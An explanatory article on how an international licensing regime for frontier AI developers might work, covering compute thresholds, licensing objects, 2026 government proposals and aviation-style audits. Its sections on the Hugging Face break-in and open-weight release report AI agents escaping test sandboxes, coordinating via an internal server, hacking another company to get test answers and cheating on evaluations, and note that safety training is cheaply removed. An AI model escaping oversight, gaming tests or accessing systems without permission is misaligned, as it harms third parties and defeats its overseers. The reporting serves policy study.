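# International licensing of several frontier AI developers under common rules

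## What an international licensing regime for frontier AI would be

An international licensing regime for frontier AI would be an arrangement among states under which nobody could develop the most capable AI models without permission. Several developers, from more than one country, could hold that permission at the same time. Each would have to meet the same safety standards (written requirements for how a developer builds, tests, secures and uses its models) and admit inspectors, and each could lose its permission. No such regime exists as of December 2026. There are national laws that cover some of the same matters, a voluntary accord in the United States, several diplomatic initiatives, and arguments that draw on the examples of nuclear power, aviation, arms control and emissions trading.

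Supporters hope that common rules would let rival developers keep competing without a race, in which each one cuts back on safety or speeds up because it expects the others to do so. It is an open question whether the rules could do that.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is the company or state body that trains one. The frontier moves every few months, which makes it hard to define in law. Legislators have therefore mostly relied on something they can count, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to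 the distance a car has traveled.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold carries "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model. There is also no settled way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns general patterns from a large dataset, while the EU counts the compute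 used for everything a developer does to raise the model's capabilities before release.

Compute is useful to a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training, an inspector can check it afterwards, and frontier training is so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, developers could use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that once took 10²⁶, which would put them below even the EU's threshold.

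Abilities also arrive unevenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and the scores jumped only at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. The article therefore recommends the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That scrutiny can use a capability threshold, a measured ability of the model, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, that brings stricter duties. (A compute quota is a different device. It caps how much compute a developer may use for a stated purpose in a stated period, so that going over it is a breach, whereas going over a threshold only brings new duties.)

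### What makes a permission a license

A license is advance permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and the holder must meet certain conditions to keep it. The licensee is the company or state body that holds the license, and the licensing body is the authority that grants and withdraws it. Revocation means withdrawing the license and taking whatever measures make the loss effective. AI policy already has a working example, though it covers chips rather than models. The United States allows sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China only under license. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H200 the most advanced chip that China can buy under license.

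People often use "licensing" loosely to mean registration, notification or certification, which are all weaker. Registration only puts a name on record. Under the EU AI Act, for example, providers of many high-risk systems will have to enter them in an EU database, but the entry needs nobody's approval. Notification tells an authority what is planned so that it can react. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposed this in November 2026 as an alternative to licensing for models with serious cyber capability. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes his scheme as confidential notice to a regulator, followed by risk assessment, mitigation and differentiated access. Certification is an assessor's statement that a product or an organization meets a standard, and a certificate is in effect a license if the law forbids trading without it. Companies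 can usually trade lawfully without a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

The best current example of a voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The companies committed to run internal controls on their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds that it has no penalties, supervising agency, government certification or detailed standard for what an auditor must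 test.

The accord's text allows that codification in law could eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees in the accord a path toward a standard of self-regulation and calls it a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A developer that never signed, or that signs and then fails its audit, may still train whatever it likes.

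### Several developers, one, or none

Licensed plurality is an order in which several frontier developers hold licenses under common rules. It has three main competitors.

States could pool their efforts in one international developer and forbid everyone else to work at the frontier. Multinational development appeals most to countries with no developer of their own. Uppsala University (2026) argues that if Sweden relies on someone else's model, its access depends on a foreign company and a foreign government, and it has no say in how the model is trained or overseen, or how fast it is developed.

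States could also ban the activity outright. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to the US broadcaster VOA. A licensing body could write narrower prohibitions into every license. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

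Alternatively, each state could keep making its own rules, roughly as states do now. Fusco compares the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia and finds that preventive rules are forming in all three, but that they differ in scope and legal force. A company may build a system in one country, host it in another and sell it everywhere, and it faces different rules in each. National action can also affect many more people than it targets. In June 2026, a US directive about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

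### Where the idea came from

In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, and others suggested bodies modeled on the UN's climate science panel or the International Civil Aviation Organization.

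Enthusiasm for a single institution faded within a year. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argued that the problems were too varied and the great powers too divided for any single body. It predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. One drawback it lists is forum shopping, in which states dissatisfied with one institution turn to another or set up their own. This is a serious problem for licensing because a developer refused by one body could look for another that would approve it.

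The nuclear comparison came back in 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general was calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

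### The argument in five premises

The case for licensed plurality needs all of the following:

1. States can define dangerous development and confine it to a few actors.
2. Outsiders can observe whether a developer complies.
3. Rivals can agree on a safety standard and keep it current.
4. A breach costs a developer more than it gains, even if the developer is state-backed, meaning that its government owns it, funds it or would protect it against an outside decision.
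5. Several developers bring benefits that one would not.

If these hold, states have good reason to license several frontier developers under common rules. Each premise is open to doubt.

The first depends on thresholds that drift over time and on licensees keeping control of the models they train. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. A single open-weight release or theft could permanently put a dangerous capability outside the small group.

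In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are confident that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is more plausible for some facts than for others, since an inspector may be able to establish how much compute a developer used without learning what the model can do. According to Uppsala University, the independent evaluator METR reported in June 2026 that an OpenAI model cheated so much on METR's tests that METR could not reliably measure the model's capabilities.

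The third premise faces an obstacle because, as Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said at the UN in September, countries do not trust one another while they compete strategically over advanced technology. The fourth premise looks like the weakest of the five, because the licensing body cannot exist without the consent of the governments that would shield their own developers from punishment.

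Only the fifth premise favors licensing several developers over a ban or a joint developer with a monopoly. Those alternatives would also require states to define the forbidden activity, detect it and deter it, so doubts about inspection count against them as well. The fifth premise is also in tension with the third and fourth, because each additional licensee is one more party to the bargaining over standards and perhaps one more company backed by a government.

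The argument has a gap even if every premise is true. Licensees could obey every rule and still race, each doing only the minimum the standard requires. To close the gap, the third premise has to mean that rivals can agree on a standard high enough that a developer that only just meets it is acceptably safe, which is much harder than agreeing on any standard at all.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

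The closest thing to a government proposal comes from Norway and Finland. On 21 September, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* alongside the UN General Assembly, and the Dutch government published it the next day. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, signed it, as did the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

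The signatories want AI companies to accept mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Støre compared that body with the IAEA, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. The proposed body would do much of what a licensing body does, but none of these requests would require developers to obtain permission or let anyone revoke it. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

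Others have made similar proposals. Five days after the launch, Balakrishnan proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, and suggested starting with comparable test methods and cross-border incident reports. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support by 23 November. The same day, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

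British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose country had stayed off the September list, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit of November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four points, which do not include licensing: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit.

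US opposition is the largest obstacle to an international licensing regime. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His government has so far refused to join other countries in limiting what American companies do with the inputs to AI, but it will work with them to protect those inputs. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

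After a summit in September, the White House also announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, so it is weak evidence that the two governments could agree on a detailed standard for developers.

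China's public statements are more favorable to control. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Zhang Jun, a former Chinese ambassador to the UN, spoke of regulating AI development and keeping the ability to "press the pause button", in remarks reproduced by CeSIA, a French AI safety center. Beijing has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with China as depositary, and the number of signatories later reached 38. Its tasks, as listed in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) by the Russian business site Клерк.ру, are exchanging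 expertise, aligning national strategies and running joint projects. The list does not include inspection or licensing, and China's general support for human control does not amount to agreeing to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

The next meetings are at the UN, where the General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, as the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI. According to Biometric Update, if the members take up Singapore's convention, they would still have to decide whether one country would recognize an evaluation carried out in another, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement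 powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

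## What a license would cover: companies, data centers, training runs or models

A licensing law has to specify which activity needs a license. This could be operating as a frontier AI developer, running a data center large enough to train frontier models, carrying out a single large training run, releasing a finished model, or using a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls the last of these internal deployment, meaning that the system is working and useful but only people and software within the developer's organization can access it.

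| Object of the license | What the licensing body must know | When it can intervene | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Who works at the frontier, who controls them and how they manage risk | At any time once the company qualifies | Small or unknown developers; anyone who already has a copy of a model |
| Data center | Where the large clusters of AI chips are and who rents them | Before a cluster opens or takes on a customer | Training spread over small sites; whatever happens to the model afterwards |
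| Training run | Planned compute and methods, then test results as training proceeds | Before and during training | Small runs that produce capable models; later changes to a model |
| Release | What the finished model can do and how the developer has protected it | After training, before outsiders get access | Theft, accidents and in-house use before release |
| Internal use | Which unreleased models are running, with what access and monitoring | From the first working version onward | Models that a developer hides or describes as mere research |

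A regime could require licenses for several of these. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of OpenAI training its models on Microsoft's hardware. Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a single license issued before development starts could set conditions for every later stage. Smith warns against regulating deployment alone, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured data center before anyone applied for a license to release it.

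American proposals differ on what a license would cover. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would license companies. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company". The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require government testing before the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes controls on training, under which only developers that accept oversight could train potentially risky models, and access to the newest chips could depend on joining.

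### Company or model

Early proposals focused on the model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed rules for general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the duties would apply before anyone knew what the model was able to do. The rules would cover the model's whole life because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, a developer may be unable to prevent misuse once the public has access, and capabilities can spread quickly beyond the developer's reach. Training compute would serve as a first filter. They considered licensing deployment and possibly development, but admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

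Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers rather than to individual models. Their best evidence is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The gains in o1 came largely from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) and from extra computation while it answered. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

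Model thresholds also make it hard to classify models that other models helped design. A licensed model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should have the same status as the licensed one, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would reward developers for not looking for those capabilities.

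They also argue that some risks come from what a developer does rather than from the properties of a single model. A developer can let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or hire a saboteur. It can also pair a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows about them. By this argument, banks are a closer comparison than drugs, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a drug usually does not change after it leaves the factory. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to do so this year. They estimate that five to ten companies are at the frontier in the United States.

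*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends model thresholds as a compromise with what regulators can measure, while conceding that any threshold draws a sharp line through risks that vary continuously. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) adds that other fields also have terms that are hard to define, and that governments can update their definitions. Those updates are not always quick. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

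Spending is also a proxy, and a very efficient developer might never reach $1 billion a year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts the claim by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, that its R1 model of January 2025 rivaled the leading systems at a fraction of their cost. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to see past such arrangements, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Their answer is persuasive within one country, but a group with subsidiaries in three countries would face three sets of courts unless the international rules counted affiliates together.

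Much of the disagreement disappears once the question of which developers a law covers is separated from the question of what it requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could cover any developer that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations and then regulate all of that developer's risky activities. American drafts have moved toward mixed criteria of this kind, based on both the company and its models. A June 2026 draft covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The framework behind Anthropic's own draft bill covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes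 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

An international regime would do better to license any developer that meets at least one of several tests than to rely on revenue, since a state laboratory may have none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests using several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, to cover dangerous narrow systems. The same approach would cover a state laboratory that trains very large models.

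### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a clear test case for what a license should cover. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May and June for research models the company did not plan to release. Many of the agents in those runs were supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May one of them left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 26 May an agent used the server to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

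After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had internet access again, and starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a hacking test. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and roughly 700 taking part in the attack.

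A license covering only release would have missed all of this, because the model chiefly responsible was never a candidate for release. Lawfare reports that OpenAI had delayed the release of the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the US government's request, but the delay did not limit internal testing.

A license for training runs or internal use would have given a licensing body several chances to act before 11 July, but only if the body had learned of the trouble. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, yet OpenAI says the people who led its response on 5 July did not know the board existed. A duty to report what management considers serious would therefore have produced few reports. The license would have to require a report, and perhaps an automatic pause, whenever a model under test gets unauthorized internet access.

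California's law covers a broad range of activity, but its duty to report incidents is much narrower. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to a California Assembly analysis, so in-house testing is within its scope. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that three of the four reportable categories require actual harm. The fourth requires that the model deceive its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. They conclude that the break-in arguably did not qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports that the break-in did not trigger the law.

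State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill would have covered the incident. He may be right, and if so, a law whose coverage depends on the model can still regulate what happens inside a company. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill takes the opposite approach. As Kwon and Casper had noted in January 2026, its enforcement begins only when a system leaves the company, however dangerous the system is before then.

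The license's drafters also need to account for where a model is tested. Meta's Muse Spark got onto the internet through an outside testing firm's misconfiguration and altered another company's systems, according to Tech Policy Press. If "internal use" meant use on the developer's premises or by its staff, the license condition would not cover a contractor's test. The condition should apply to the unreleased model wherever it runs.

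### Small models, retrained models and split runs

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Suppose training the small model takes 10²³ operations and training the larger one took 10²⁶. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the small model is a thousand times below it if only its own training counts, but just above it if the larger model's training counts too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the training of the larger "teacher" model, along with abandoned branches of a training effort, so that developers cannot leave out large parts of their work.

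That rule works when one company owns both models, but it works badly when an outsider collects answers from somebody else's chatbot. It could require a university group to get a license to train a modest model on a few thousand of those answers. Licensing companies does not help either if the outsider is small. At most, a licensing body could require the larger model's owner to watch for bulk collection of its outputs.

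Heavy further training of an existing model is easier to cover if the license counts all the training in a model's history, not just the newest run. Such training matters more than it used to. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that progress is shifting away from ever larger pre-training runs, which would undermine rules based on the size of those runs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a reinforcement learning run. A license for the original run alone would not have covered this later, dangerous stage. A licensed company could instead report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it trains or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, so nobody would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

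Light retraining would be almost impossible to license. Gomes cites an experiment in which retraining on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a commercial model's safety training. A computation threshold low enough to catch such retraining would be unusable.

Developers can get around data-center rules in particular by splitting a training run across sites. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Two clusters just below the limit could in theory do the same work in about six, and neither operator would have to report anything. Adding up the developer's use across all sites solves the problem if the sites are in one country and the developer is honest. If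 the sites are in several countries, each national authority sees only part of the run until the authorities pool their records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check for split training, distillation or retraining.

### Open-weight release

Open-weight releases are the only kind a licensing body cannot undo. Tech Policy Press argues that a planned open-weight version of Muse Spark should go through the same testing as the earlier version, which Meta offered only as an online service. If anything, the tests should be stricter. Since anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its refusals, the licensing body would have to judge how dangerous the model is without them.

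Refusing to permit open-weight releases has drawbacks. Gomes points out that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the graphics processors used for AI, and that open-weight models are one of the few ways for other countries to build their own systems. He expects tight restrictions to push users toward smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, objects that whoever controls a powerful secret model can shape what people believe. These are good reasons to approve most open-weight releases, but weaker reasons to skip the review, which would apply only to models near the frontier.

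Licensing every later modification of a model would be impractical, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Regulators would therefore have to decide whether to license a model before it is published. Their decision would bind only developers inside the regime, so a frontier model published in a country outside it would still be available everywhere.

### Which combination covers the most

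Licensing the company would be easiest to administer, because there are so few frontier developers and the license's conditions can apply to everything they train, test and use. The license needs explicit conditions on internal use, above all on isolation and incident reports, or it would again fail to cover a case like the Hugging Face one. Large training runs would need advance notice, with a power to halt them, but not a separate license each time. Advance notice and a power to halt would also be enough for models that a developer offers as an online service, since the developer can withdraw them. Open-weight releases of frontier models would need individual approval.

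Data centers could be required only to register large clusters and identify the customers who use them. The licensing body would still need this requirement, because company licenses alone would give it no way to find a developer that never applied.

The closest American bill to a licensing law is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, although it would not require permission to develop AI. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). According to an opinion newsletter, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill's strictest tier applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, counting affiliates, and includes outside review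 of models in internal use. The newsletter also raises the concern that a shortage of approved reviewers would hold up new competitors. This concern becomes more serious as more activities need approval.

Even the full combination leaves out distilled models built by small outsiders, cheap alterations to published weights, and developers in countries that never joined. It also leaves out specialized models, such as those that design toxic compounds, unless they have their own threshold. The largest gap would open if models well behind the frontier became dangerous too. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to that. Strict limits on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from the models that get through.

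## Who would issue the licenses

An international agency could license developers itself. Alternatively, national regulators could issue the licenses while an international body checked that the regulators were doing their job. Under a third option, the countries that supply advanced chips could refuse to sell them to any country without an approved regulator.

Suppose a British company trains its models at a data center in the United Arab Emirates and sells access to them in Brazil. Britain can give orders to the company, the UAE can shut the data center, and Brazil can stop the sales, but no single country can do all three.

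*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the international bodies proposed for AI into four types. A commission would assess the science, a safety project would do research, a collaborative would develop and share AI systems, and a governance organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Only the governance organization could license developers. It might monitor compliance by collecting countries' self-reports, auditing their regulators, or inspecting large data centers. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

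### One agency for every developer

If an international agency issued the licenses, the British company would apply to it before training. The agency would review the company's plans in London, inspect the data center in the UAE, set conditions, and test the model before anyone in Brazil could buy access. The same officials would see the whole project, so the company could not hide a large training run by splitting it among countries. No country could attract developers by offering a lenient regulator.

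To do this work, the agency's staff would need to know in detail how each developer builds its models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) says that if an international body scrutinized the most advanced companies, the companies' methods would probably leak. Inspectors could learn algorithms and training settings, and hackers could steal the agency's files. The independent audits that Martin and Kelly favor would address this risk only if the auditors could work without learning the methods.

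Sanctions are a bigger difficulty. The agency could withdraw the company's license, but it would have no police, so it would need Britain to close the company's laboratory or the UAE to cut off the company's computers. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could refer the breach to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues consider that route too political and too slow for AI. It would probably fail altogether in this example, because Britain has a veto on the Council.

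The participating countries could instead pass laws making the agency's decisions binding on their companies. Each government would then have to let an international body close one of its most valuable firms, perhaps because rival states voted for it. The United States, which rejects global regulation of AI, is very unlikely to agree.

### National regulators with an international auditor

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than license companies. It would check whether a country's laws and regulator met a minimum international standard. National regulators would deal with the companies and keep most of the information they gathered within the country.

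To earn a certificate, a country might have to require three kinds of license:

- A license for each frontier model, perhaps above 10²⁴ operations of training compute. The developer would describe its training methods, data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside party would assess the risks.
- A license for any company that trains models above a certain amount of compute. The company would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed earlier rules.
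- A license for large data centers, perhaps those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

The figures are only illustrations, and the first is already too low. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so it would cover many models well behind the frontier.

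In the example, the British regulator would presumably license the company, and the UAE's regulator would license the data center. If the UAE had too few experts, it could ask the International AI Organization to monitor developers on its behalf, though it would still have to impose any penalties itself. If the company broke the rules, the national regulators would act first. The organization would step in only if they failed to, and it would then withdraw the country's certificate.

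Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to them. In a stricter version of the plan, a country would have to write both restrictions into its own law to be certified.

Countries often fail to enforce agreements because punishing a violator is a burden each would rather leave to the others. Under the stricter version, the penalties would apply automatically, and stopping them would take political effort. But the departure of a few major markets could set off a chain of exits. Trager and colleagues accept that the agreement might then shrink to its weaker form or collapse.

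Another problem with the import ban is that it depends on where a model was trained. A British company that trained its model in the UAE would lose its Brazilian customers if the UAE lost its certificate, even if the company had done nothing wrong. If Britain lost its certificate and the UAE kept one, the company could apparently keep selling in Brazil. The treaty would have to require certificates from both the owner's country and the country where training takes place.

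Second, the ban would be hard to enforce on anything other than AI services. Brazil could block a website or fine a company that sold access to an uncertified model, but its customs officers could not tell by looking at a machine part whether an uncertified model had helped design it.

The owner's country may also intervene. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, explains that the Commerce Department had required a license to provide the models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Public access to one of them, Fable 5, did not return for 18 days. Britain could similarly cut off the Brazilian customers in the example, whatever the UAE's regulator had approved. An international regime would therefore need a rule for when one regulator approves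 what another forbids.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews and to work toward mutual recognition, in which allies would accept one another's reviews. Mutual recognition would be easier to start than a global organization. But each ally would have to take the quality of the others' reviews largely on trust, which is the problem that outside audits are meant to solve.

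### Audits of countries in aviation and finance

These audits are modeled mainly on those in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate safety laws, a working regulator, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make airlines fix the problems inspectors find. For the worst failings, ICAO issues a formal notice called a "significant safety concern" to warn other governments that the country is not keeping unsafe operators out of the air. ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the other governments decide how to respond.

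Other countries often help a state that falls short in an audit. Trager and colleagues cite the Kyrgyz Republic, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved its significant safety concern.

Countries with large markets impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's regulator fell short and lowered the country's rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. Mexico did not regain the higher rating until September 2023.

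The Mexican case supports the idea behind certification, because the airlines had a strong commercial reason to want a better regulator at home. But the process took 28 months, and a frontier AI developer could train several generations of models before its government had fixed a failing regulator. The penalty was also fairly mild, because the airlines kept their existing routes. A similar penalty for AI would leave dangerous models on the market if they were already there.

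Aviation has also become much safer. Trager and colleagues report 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft, engines and navigation improved greatly over the same period, so one cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain came from auditing governments.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, provides similar evidence. It publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls, and many countries that are not full members adopt its standards. The share of countries in compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that outside assessment and the threat of listing can change national laws, but much weaker evidence that money laundering fell, which Trager and colleagues note is hard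 to measure. The third model, the International Maritime Organization, is relevant mainly to the stricter version of their plan, because some of the organization's rules already require countries to put enforcement provisions into their own laws.

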